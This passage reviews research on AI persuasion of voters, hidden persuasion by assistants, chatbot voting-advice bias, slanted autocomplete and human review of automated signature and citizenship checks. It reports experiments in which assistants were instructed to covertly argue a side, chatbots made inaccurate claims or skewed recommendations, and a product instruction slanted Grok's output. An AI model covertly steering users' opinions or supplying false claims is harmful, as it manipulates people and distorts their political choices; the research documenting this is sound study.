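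The training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, probably because a model told to supply many facts soon runs short of good ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review, although the researchers relied on an AI tool to check the claims.

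### AI against debaters and canvassers

Results like these do not show whether a skilled person would have done just as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions, without telling the people being persuaded whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

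| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Making the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly worked better. With messages of about 50 words and a delay of about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI had averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

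The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These correlations between group averages fit the earlier finding that people respond to the amount of information they receive, but they don't prove that adding a false claim persuades anyone.

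In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that repeated conversations might sustain the effect of a single one or add to it, but they did not test this.

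### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The typical participant in that study spent 14 minutes being argued with about politics, which people rarely choose to do. A company that wanted to influence its users might instead slip its arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez and colleagues tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a specially built assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

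For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans hold firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

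The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single open conversation by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the result by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested discussion topics to everyone's home page. But low exposure explains only part of the gap. People in the hidden-persuasion group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued for the intended side. Dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives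 an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people actually reached, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Another reason is that the assistant's arguments were brief. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but people might have seen the hidden arguments weeks before their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opportunity for hidden persuasion in the previous 24 hours, its estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Comparing 1 point with 21 therefore probably exaggerates the difference that would remain a few months later.

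Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that hidden influence is stronger than open persuasion. People can't resist an attempt they don't notice, but an attempt that must go unnoticed has to be brief and infrequent, which weakens it more than the lack of resistance helps it. The chatbot that hid its intent to sell sponsored books also sold fewer of them than the one that argued openly. Users partly noticed the political assistant's influence, too. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to go on using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

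Hidden influence can have a larger effect when the user is already asking about the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Epstein and Robertson's participants were also looking for information about the candidates when they saw the biased rankings. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote gives it an opportunity to persuade them that the assistant in the main experiment usually lacked.

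### Voters who ask for advice

Few chatbot conversations so far include requests for voting advice. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for late September 2026, when about 0.51% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. More people are open to asking for such advice, particularly younger people. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

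Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested the voting advice that chatbots give. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with that of two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The regulator's press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

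GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* notes that the two favoured parties were polling at 20% and 16%, but polling is the wrong comparison because the test used an equal number of profiles for each of the 15 parties in parliament. If every profile had matched its own party, two parties would have come first in only about 13% of cases. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a chatbot picks what looks like a safe choice on the user's side of the spectrum. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

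A German study gives a more favourable picture. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked it to recommend a party to each. The views covered taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy. To judge the advice, they scored how well each party fitted each voter:

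fit = −Σ w|x − z|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, from 1 to 11, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the importance of the issue to the voter, from 1 to 5. A two-point disagreement subtracts ten points if the issue has the highest importance and two points if it has the lowest.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini recommended a party that fitted better than the one they had chosen. It recommended a worse fit in just over 10% of cases. The gains were largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who are also the least likely to use a conventional voting aid. People vote for reasons other than three policy issues, as Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge, so a vote that scores poorly on this measure may still be sensible.

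But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a conventional matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Advice can therefore bring most users closer to their own views and still skew the overall vote if enough people follow it. No individual user could notice the skew.

Local elections seem harder for chatbots, probably because less has been written about the parties. NL Times reported in March 2026 that the Dutch regulator had warned of chatbots ignoring local parties ahead of municipal elections. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a parliamentary exchange from the same month, concerned websites that used AI to match residents of Gouda, Leiden and other places with parties. Press reports said that some of the sites gave false information and recommended parties that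 were not standing. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, replied that no Dutch authority had the power to act against such sites for being unreliable. The creator of one site, which was built on Claude, had already taken it offline.

Questions about voting procedures have definite answers, so errors are easier to count. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about procedures were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate ranged from one answer in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, though OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings. When NPR pressed five chatbots to name candidates to vote for, four produced lists.

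These errors should be weighed against what voters would do otherwise. Yamil Velez, who led the experiment on hidden persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters will not spend hours in a county office researching their options. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that the tools have since become more accurate. States United's *AI and Elections* also found that accuracy was improving before the midterms, but that answers from ChatGPT and Google were still incomplete and inconsistent.

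### Opinions, votes and election results

Large randomised experiments in several countries provide strong evidence that AI can change the opinions people state. Part of the effect lasts for weeks or months. Its size varies widely by subject, from a point or two for Harris voters who heard the case for Trump to 21 points on basic income, a policy few people had thought much about.

AI can probably change votes, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments observed how people actually voted. Lin and colleagues asked people how they intended to vote, and the referendum on basic income was imaginary. The donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closest to measuring a real act. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional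 canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. So persuasion can affect what people do, at least when the action costs little and follows immediately. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

None of them shows that AI has changed an election result either. That would require persuasion to reach enough people, push them mostly in one direction, and last until polling day. A poll cited by Anchor Change found that 9% of US voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote. If one conversation moved each of them 21 points towards the same side, overall support would shift by about 1.9 points, or about 0.6 if a third of the effect lasted. A shift of that size could decide a close race, but the assumptions are extreme, because chatbots don't all favour the same side and voters hold firmer views on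 presidential candidates than on basic income.

The Dutch election illustrates that a biased recommendation does not necessarily decide the result. Both parties that the chatbots favoured lost seats, and D66, which they seldom put first, narrowly won. The chatbots may still have gained the two parties some votes, but nobody can tell from the result.

Voters' exposure to AI-written answers could also grow quickly without their choosing to use a chatbot. Anchor Change cites another poll in which 62% of voters planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google now includes AI-written summaries in its results.

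### Checking advice with the adviser's own facts

Chatbot companies can point out that the voter makes the final decision. This protects voters who already know what the parties stand for, since they can reject a recommendation that doesn't fit. But the people who gain most from the advice know the least about politics, and they are likely to ask the chatbot to explain its choice. If it has misunderstood a party's position on immigration, it will tend to recommend the party to the wrong voters and then misdescribe the position when they ask. Because the explanation supports the recommendation, these voters will find nothing to correct.

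People are also poor at spotting false claims in a persuasive conversation. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Yet checking claims is one of the main uses voters have in mind for AI. In the poll that Anchor Change describes, 43% of those who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it this way.

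A better check uses evidence that the chatbot did not write. The German service Wahl.Chat bases its answers on party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a question, as its founder Michel Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. A voter can compare such an answer with the manifesto, or enter the same views into StemWijzer, whose method is public. An election office can confirm a registration deadline. None of these checks would reveal a tilt like the one towards the AfD. To find that, someone has to test many profiles, as the Dutch regulator did. Even those tests may miss what real users see, because chatbots' answers can vary between users, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*.

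Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, advises voters to ask chatbots about the parties instead of asking for a recommendation. This leaves more of the judgment to the voter. In his research, participants without a university education felt better informed after using a chatbot. But asking only for facts does not remove the chatbot's influence, since the voter still depends on its selection of facts, and the most persuasive models in these experiments worked mainly by supplying information.

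## Writing assistants that shift the opinions of their users

Autocomplete is harder to recognise as a source of opinions than a chatbot that answers a voter's question about a party, because the user does the writing and the software only proposes the next few words. It is also a small human-in-the-loop system, in which the user accepts each proposal with a keystroke, edits it or ignores it, and nothing enters the text without their consent. The user is better placed than most reviewers, since they only have to decide whether the words say what they think.

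Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show that a writing assistant can change its users' opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society, in at least five sentences. A third of the participants wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, about a second and a half after they paused. For half of these participants, hidden instructions directed the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. Of the complete sentences it suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

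Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so "twice as likely" probably means twice the odds. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of sentences praising social media from 28% to about 44%, and the critical assistant raised the share criticising it from 38% to about 55%.

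The assistants also shifted writers' opinions. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than the shift of about 0.5 in the text. Velez and colleagues obtained a shift in attitudes of about the same size with a paid chat about social media.

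Most users did not notice the slant. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the result. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the team found the same effect when it repeated the experiment on another topic.

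### Divisive issues, warnings and debriefing

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers later ran two experiments on more contentious questions, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. Those who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the position it promoted than unaided writers did. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

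The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Unlike in the 2023 study, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand. People with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and the control group did not. The slant was liberal on some topics and conservative on others, so the effect is not limited to one political direction. Three-quarters of those who saw the slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

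Williams-Ceci expected a warning to help, because earlier participants had rarely noticed the bias. The researchers told some people that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, a co-author of both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. But the experiment split its participants among four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

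Warnings have worked better outside writing assistants. They weakened the effect of biased search rankings, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades people less in chat when they believe it is politically biased. One possible reason for the difference is that a searcher can respond to a warning by opening results further down the page, whereas a writer who learns that an assistant is biased has no list of the arguments it left out.

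### Arguments, writing and saved effort

Participants may simply have found the arguments in the suggestions convincing. Those who read the same arguments in the fixed list moved less, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. But they may also have read the arguments less carefully, since people can skim a list, whereas the suggestions kept appearing at the cursor. Jakesch and colleagues add that their participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weaker evidence, because a suggestion could supply an argument within seconds of the first pause.

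Another explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci suggests three ways this might happen. Writers might adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or recall one side's arguments more easily after working with them. Any of these could explain why debriefing failed, since someone who has built their own case for a view still has that case after learning that the assistant was biased. But the people who read the list also wrote an essay, so comparing them with the assistant's users does not isolate the effect of writing.

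Roughly 30% of the assistant's users in the testing experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse, they may differ from the control group in other ways. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who refused everything probably started out more opposed to testing than average, which would make their shift look smaller than it was. Their shift suggests that people don't have to copy the assistant's words for their opinions to change. They could still have persuaded themselves by expressing its ideas in their own words.

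Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs of such borrowing. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions with a slanted assistant, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about that topic in their own words. Part of this link could run the other way, because an assistant that continues a user's text tends to suggest topics the user has already raised. But some interviewees described taking up ideas they would not have thought of, and others wrote about a suggested topic to argue against it.

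The convenience of accepting an assistant's text explains some of the change in what participants wrote. Jakesch and colleagues scored posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, each assistant moved the score by about 0.38, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers did not assign writing times, so quick writers may have differed in other ways, but the effect on slower writers shows that haste is not the only cause. Convenience also would not change people's answers to a later survey, unless accepting the text had changed their minds.

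Bhat and colleagues found that users took about 31% of their text from the writing assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading its suggestions. The assistant may have saved them mental effort instead, since several interviewees said that judging a finished sentence was easier than composing one.

Together, the experiments make it unlikely that the arguments alone or convenience alone caused the shift in opinion. But they cannot distinguish between the three forms of self-persuasion, as Williams-Ceci acknowledges. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning some users to read suggestions that they cannot accept.

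### Slant in ordinary models

Researchers slanted these assistants on purpose, and most products are less one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people use real assistants repeatedly, so the effects of a weaker slant might still add up. None of these experiments measured whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine ordinary models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. Models from all five families tested shifted the opinions expressed, generally in similar directions. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. The researchers used software to score the opinions and counted only edits that left a post on the same side of the issue. Because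 different companies' models lean in similar ways, a user who checks one assistant's edit with another may not notice the slant.

Other studies have found changes that don't favour one side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then edited versions by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until these reflected their opinion. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when AI had helped. But in a user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026), heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The task may explain the difference, since Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's position before it wrote.

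Simple polishing may be safer, but it can still change what a text says. Abdulhai and colleagues found that even edits limited to grammar altered the meaning. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept the core content of the texts they polished, although writing styles became more alike. But a post can keep its main point while arguing it more strongly, as many of the posts in Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiment did.

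A company can introduce a stronger slant through the instructions it gives a model, much as Jakesch and colleagues did. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on X that uses the Grok model to explain other people's posts. They ran X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok supplied claims supporting a post's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights than when it supported them. The researchers traced this difference to a guideline that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives"; without the guideline, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The feature adds context to posts and does not complete sentences, but the audit shows that a single instruction can slant the output of a product already in use.

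These studies of ordinary models measured texts and readers' impressions. Whether slant of this strength changes the writer's own opinion remains an open question.

### Approving one sentence at a time

A writer, like the user of a dating app, has only their own opinion to judge a suggestion against. Bhat and colleagues describe how writers stop asking what they think about the subject and start asking whether they agree with the sentence on the screen. One interviewee noticed that he had moved away from his original neutral position but was content, because he could have removed anything he disagreed with. But by then he was checking the text against the opinion he held after using the assistant.

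Suppose a writer starts at 3 on a five-point scale and accepts any sentence within one point of their own view. If they accept a suggestion at 4 and it moves their view to 3.5, they will also sincerely accept one at 4.5, which they would have rejected at the start. The slant in the 2023 posts did not build up this way, so such drift, if it happens, is more likely over many documents than within one.

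Approval can fail as a check even when the writer's opinion doesn't change, because the assistant selects what the writer judges. Another interviewee had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Trust can also make users check less carefully. One interviewee read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

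In the 2023 experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants an assistant that either praised or attacked social media, and opinions shifted toward the assistant's position in both groups. Some participants may have been learning harmlessly, since people often revise their views when they meet a good argument, but what they learned would have depended on which side they were assigned.

Making users more selective may not be enough. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, 2026) found that people relied less on an assistant's suggestions after learning what values it had. But people who accepted no suggestions in the testing experiment still changed their opinions, so lower reliance does not guarantee that opinions stay the same. In a randomised experiment with students, *Think Before You Accept* (2026) found that having to justify each accepted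 suggestion in writing helped them tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, though some treated the task superficially. This remedy suits academic revisions, which can be sound or flawed, but it might backfire with opinions, because writing out reasons for accepting a slanted sentence helps users persuade themselves.

Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, according to Science News Explores. This gives him a record to compare with the final text. The record helps only if the writer rereads it, and participants in the four-topic experiment changed their opinions even though they had stated them weeks earlier.

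A company could reduce the slant before the user sees it, but its users might not reward it. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better, although most writers did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Warning another group of writers about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI text. When the researchers trained a system to select less distorted versions, users accepted its text less often. A company that tunes its assistant to produce text users accept could therefore end up with more distortion.

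## Election officials who review ballots and voters flagged by software

Whether a voter signed a ballot envelope is a matter of fact, unlike whether an autocompleted sentence expresses the writer's opinion, which only the writer can judge. An election worker who compares signatures can therefore be right or wrong, but election offices rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong, because nobody watched the voter sign and a good forgery looks like a genuine signature.

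Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, began using software for part of this work in 2020, and court records from lawsuits over that year's election describe the procedure. The fullest account is in *Law v. Whitmer* (2020), in which Republican candidates for presidential elector tried to overturn Joe Biden's win in the state.

### How software checks a signature

The county runs each returned envelope through a sorting machine called Agilis. The machine photographs the envelope, checks for a signature, weighs it to check that it holds only one ballot, and reads a barcode to confirm that the ballot belongs to the current election. Its software then compares the signature with one from the voter's registration file and gives it a score from 1 to 100. In a 2020 court filing, the Nevada Attorney General described this step as artificial intelligence.

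If a signature's score reaches the threshold the county has set, the ballot goes forward for counting without anyone looking at the signature. If the score is lower, an election worker compares the two signatures on a screen. A worker who is unsure passes the case on, and the signature is compared with every one the county holds for that voter. Cases still in doubt go to the registrar, who runs the county's elections. One confident worker can accept a signature, but at least two employees must agree that it differs in "multiple, significant and obvious respects" to reject it. The voter can then confirm that the ballot is theirs, which election offices call curing it.

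Reviewers in this arrangement can accept a ballot if the software scored its genuine signature too low, but they can't catch a forgery it scored too high, because that ballot is counted without human review. A higher threshold for automatic acceptance would send more forgeries to reviewers, but it would also give them more work and put more genuine signatures under suspicion.

Reviewers also know that they see only signatures the software did not accept. This gives them a reason to doubt each signature before they start comparing, and how much weight that reason deserves depends on why signatures get low scores.

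### Clark County in 2020

Clark County set the threshold at 40, below the machine's preset of 50, and the Republican candidates argued that this was too low. Jeff Ellington, president of Runbeck, which sells the machine, testified that the score is not a percentage and that any setting between 15 and 85 would give much the same results. If so, few signatures score between those values, and choosing 40 instead of 50 hardly mattered. Ellington had a commercial interest in the answer, but the court found his testimony credible.

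The court's figures allow a rough reconstruction of what happened to the county's mail ballots.

| Stage | Ballots | Share of all mail ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Received | about 455,000 | 100% |
| Accepted by the machine alone | about 136,000 | 30% |
| Sent to a person | about 318,000 | 70% |
| Initially rejected for a signature mismatch | 6,864 | 1.51% |
| Cured by the voter | 5,506 | 1.21% |
| Finally rejected for a mismatch | 1,358 | 0.30% |

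Reviewers accepted about 98% of the signatures the machine referred to them, so a low score was a very weak sign of a problem. Many of the county's reference signatures were poor-quality images from the Department of Motor Vehicles. The software cannot read signatures below a certain resolution, so it refers them to a person regardless of the voter's handwriting. Reviewers who noticed this had good reason to disregard the referral. But they may also have risked missing forgeries, since someone who has just accepted hundreds of signatures in a row may no longer expect one.

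Cures are the closest measure of error in these figures. Four out of five voters whose signatures reviewers rejected cured their ballots by confirming them, so at least that share of the rejected voters were probably genuine. Some of the other 1,358 were probably genuine too, and their votes did not count.

Michael Herron, an expert for the Democratic side, found that at most 0.00054% of the 5.1 million ballots cast in Nevada from 2012 to 2020, or about 28, were illegal. By that count, signature review stops many more genuine voters than fraudulent ones, at least until the genuine voters cure their ballots. But the count covers only detected fraud in elections that already had safeguards, and more people might try to vote in another person's name if nobody checked.

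Washoe County, which did not use the machine, initially rejected 1.53% of its mail ballots, almost the same share as Clark County. The court took this as a sign that nothing had gone wrong. The similar rates are reassuring, but they fit two explanations. The software may have accepted only signatures that a person would also have accepted, leaving all the doubtful ones to reviewers. Or it may have accepted some doubtful signatures while reviewers, primed by the low scores, were harsher on the rest. The totals are not enough to tell which happened, and the two counties' voters may also differ.

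The lawsuits did not settle how accurate the software was. In *Kraus v. Cegavske*, a state judge ruled that Nevada law required a check of each signature but did not require a person to do it. He found no evidence that the machine's setting had let a fraudulent ballot through or invalidated a good one. The complaint in *Stokke v Cegavske* (2020) alleged that the software had accepted a ballot that plaintiff Jill Stokke never signed. A federal judge refused to stop the county from using the machine, citing "little to no evidence" that it was malfunctioning. The court in *Law v. Whitmer* likewise found no proof of wrongly accepted signatures. These rulings were reasonable, since the challengers had to prove their case and did not. But the court's account of the software gives no error rate, and a wrong acceptance that no person reviews leaves little evidence.

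### Nevada's rules in 2026

Nevada election officials check signatures electronically and, if needed, manually, and it still takes two workers to find a mismatch (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's how Nevada's mail and in-person voting works*). About 2,300 ballots needed a cure in the first six days of early voting in the 2026 general election. In 2024, about 9,000 ballots statewide did not count because voters had not fixed their signatures.

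People still check most mail-ballot signatures in Clark County. The signature verification machine typically accepts only 20% to 25% of them, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?*, and bipartisan teams trained in signature comparison handle doubtful cases.

The main change since 2020 is that state law now requires people to check some of the signatures the machine accepts. A section of the *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022) that took effect in January 2022 requires county clerks to have election officers from more than one party review at least 1% of these signatures each day, and to report on each audit in writing. *Nevada Regulations § 293.339* requires the sample to be random. *Nevada Statutes* (2026) includes a matching section for city elections, which also requires a test before the election to ensure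 the software applies the same standards as a person would.

A 1% audit can reveal a serious malfunction but will often miss rare errors. At Clark County's 2020 volume, the officers would check about 1,360 of the 136,000 signatures that the machine accepted. If 5% of those acceptances were wrong, the sample would contain about 68 bad signatures. If 0.1% were wrong, 136 bad ballots would get through, and the sample would probably contain one or two of them, with a one-in-four chance of containing none. The officers would also have to recognise a bad signature while knowing that the software had accepted every signature in the sample. These are the usual conditions for automation bias. In the ordinary review queue, officers see signatures that the software did not accept.

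Nevada also audits the people who check signatures. If an employee has an "irregular acceptance or rejection rate", the *Nevada Administrative Code* requires the clerk to retrain them or take them off the job. Like a count of overrides, these rates don't show whether a worker rejected the right signatures, and they would not reveal a mistake that everyone in an office makes.

Other places that use Agilis may have different safeguards, because election rules differ from state to state. In 2020 the judge in *Kraus* listed Cook County in Illinois, Salt Lake City and Houston among its users. Federal rules on mail voting are also in dispute. President Trump issued an executive order in March 2026 seeking federal control of it, and more than two dozen states sued. Reynolds and Mueller (2026), in *Nevada elections chief blasts Trump admin as "careless"*, report that a federal judge temporarily halted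 the new mail-ballot rules and that the administration appealed.

### Voters flagged as noncitizens

Officials also review software's output when they look for noncitizens on the voter rolls. The Trump administration has urged states to do this with SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system built to check the immigration status of people who apply for public benefits. SAVE looks people up in government databases and returns the citizenship status it finds. Although this is record matching rather than AI, it can mislead a reviewer in the same way, because an official may take the status in a record to be the voter's actual status. For example, someone who became a citizen years after getting a Social Security number may still appear in an old record as a noncitizen.

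A Bipartisan Policy Center report from December 2026 found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged as possible noncitizens were US citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). State officials had already complained of faulty data by July, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026). In *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, a brief for the Brennan Center, a voting rights advocacy group, Singh (2026) warns that misuse of the tool could disenfranchise Americans.

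According to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026), the December report nevertheless describes SAVE as valuable for a first screen. This is consistent with the tool's error rate, because a flag that is wrong about one time in five justifies reviewing someone's file but not cancelling their registration. An official who confirmed every flag would remove 22 citizens from the rolls for every 100 people flagged.

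Human review is well worth having at that error rate. By the break-even formula, the catch rate needs to be only about 3.5 times the false override rate. An official who mistakenly clears 2% of the real noncitizens therefore needs to catch just over 7% of the wrong flags, which should be easy for anyone who looks for a passport or naturalisation record. The bigger danger is that officials won't look, because they can come to trust flags that usually prove correct. Clark County's signature reviewers, by contrast, became more inclined to accept the voter as they gained experience.

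The 22% describes SAVE's errors, not those of the officials who acted on its results. It combines citizens whom an official cleared after a quick look at the file with any who had to send in proof or lost their registration. Judging the officials' review would require knowing how many people were in each group. The figure also leaves out any noncitizens on the rolls whom SAVE failed to flag.

### What experiments with officials and teachers found

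Experiments on other public decisions give some idea of how officials might respond to a flag, though not all of them find the expected bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first study, of 605 people, those who saw the algorithm's prediction were not significantly more likely to follow it than those who saw the expert's.

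The second study, with 904 people, repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with existing beliefs selective adherence.

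When the researchers tested 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The test came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study can't show whether the caution would last or whether officials elsewhere share it.

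These studies define automation bias more narrowly than usual, as following an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. People who followed both equally against the evidence would show no bias by this measure but would still be poor reviewers. Selective adherence would be a particular concern with citizenship flags. Naturalised citizens are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because of old records, and an official might find a wrong flag more believable when the voter has a foreign-sounding name. No published research has tested whether election officials respond this way.

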